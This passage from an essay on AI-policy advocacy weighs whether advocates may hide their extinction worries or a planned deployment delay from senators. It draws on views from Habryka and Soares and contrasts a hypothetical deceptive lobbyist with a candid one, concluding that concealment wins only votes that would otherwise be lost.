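Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected to people in Washington who recruited friends into important policy jobs while asking them to play down the friendship. He had no complaint about people who find the subject hard to explain. He would hide things from an authoritarian government, or help a gay friend keep their sexuality private in a hostile society. He thought concealment required a serious fear that the other person would do something quite unreasonable with the truth, and that believing their worries were mistaken wasn't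 enough. He also feared that people who discovered this sort of concealment might never trust the group again.

Neither OliviaJ nor Habryka was discussing a plan like Dave's, but their standards apply to it. Under OliviaJ's rule, a direct question about staffing would expose him. Habryka's would require him to argue that a senator is being unreasonable if she votes against a delay she doesn't want.

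Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that candour also works better. *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025) discusses SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. Soares describes the bill as more or less asking AI companies for annual safety reports. He had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about the risk of extinction. After the veto, one of them concluded that the bill had already been slightly too controversial. Soares concluded that politicians had found it fishy that people who supposedly believed everyone might die were asking for annual reports.

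He admits that the veto fits both explanations. His better evidence is the response to a blunt book about extinction that he and Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote. Of the roughly seven national security professionals they asked to endorse it, five praised it strongly. But most of the elected officials they approached declined to comment, and no member of Congress who had praised the book privately would do so publicly at that point. The response is more encouraging about getting a blunt argument heard than about winning 60 votes in the Senate.

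His view is also easier to accept because it has limits. By courage he means naming the problem plainly, and he is happy for people to do so politely and to work with a senator who disagrees. One commenter agreed that people who share their worries should do it without embarrassment, but wasn't convinced that they must always share them. Martin could accept that version. Under it, he can talk about testing for a whole meeting without mentioning extinction, as long as he doesn't deny the worry when asked.

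A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance* comes closest to openly supporting Dave, claiming that politics as it stands requires some deception, or at least lies by omission. Many voters would agree that deception is common. Chicago Booth cites a 2025 Pew survey across 25 countries in which almost half the people asked thought that honest elected officials were rare or didn't exist. But if senators already expect lobbyists to deceive them, an advocate known for telling the truth has an unusual advantage, and Dave would be giving that up.

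### What concealment adds

In the Senate imagined earlier, Helen could tell the 25 members who want a slowdown about the delay and keep their votes. The 40 who want no licence would vote against a licensing law whatever Dave told them. Dave gains only the votes of the 35 who want careful reviews by hiding the delay, and he gains them because those senators would vote against the law if they knew.

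An advocate might say that he is really hiding the plan from the AI companies, which would fight an open pause much harder than a licensing bill. That could work for a while, but the companies employ people to read spending bills, and they would probably notice the shortage of reviewers before the senators did.

He might also say that some of the 35 would refuse for bad reasons, such as fear of industry money, and that he is only helping them do what they would do if they were braver. A few may thank him later. But he can't tell in advance who they are, and the others would refuse because they had thought about it and wanted the models released after testing.

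Helen has to persuade those senators, perhaps by agreeing to a shorter delay or a fixed end date. Dave can skip that work only by getting them to vote for a delay they would have voted against.
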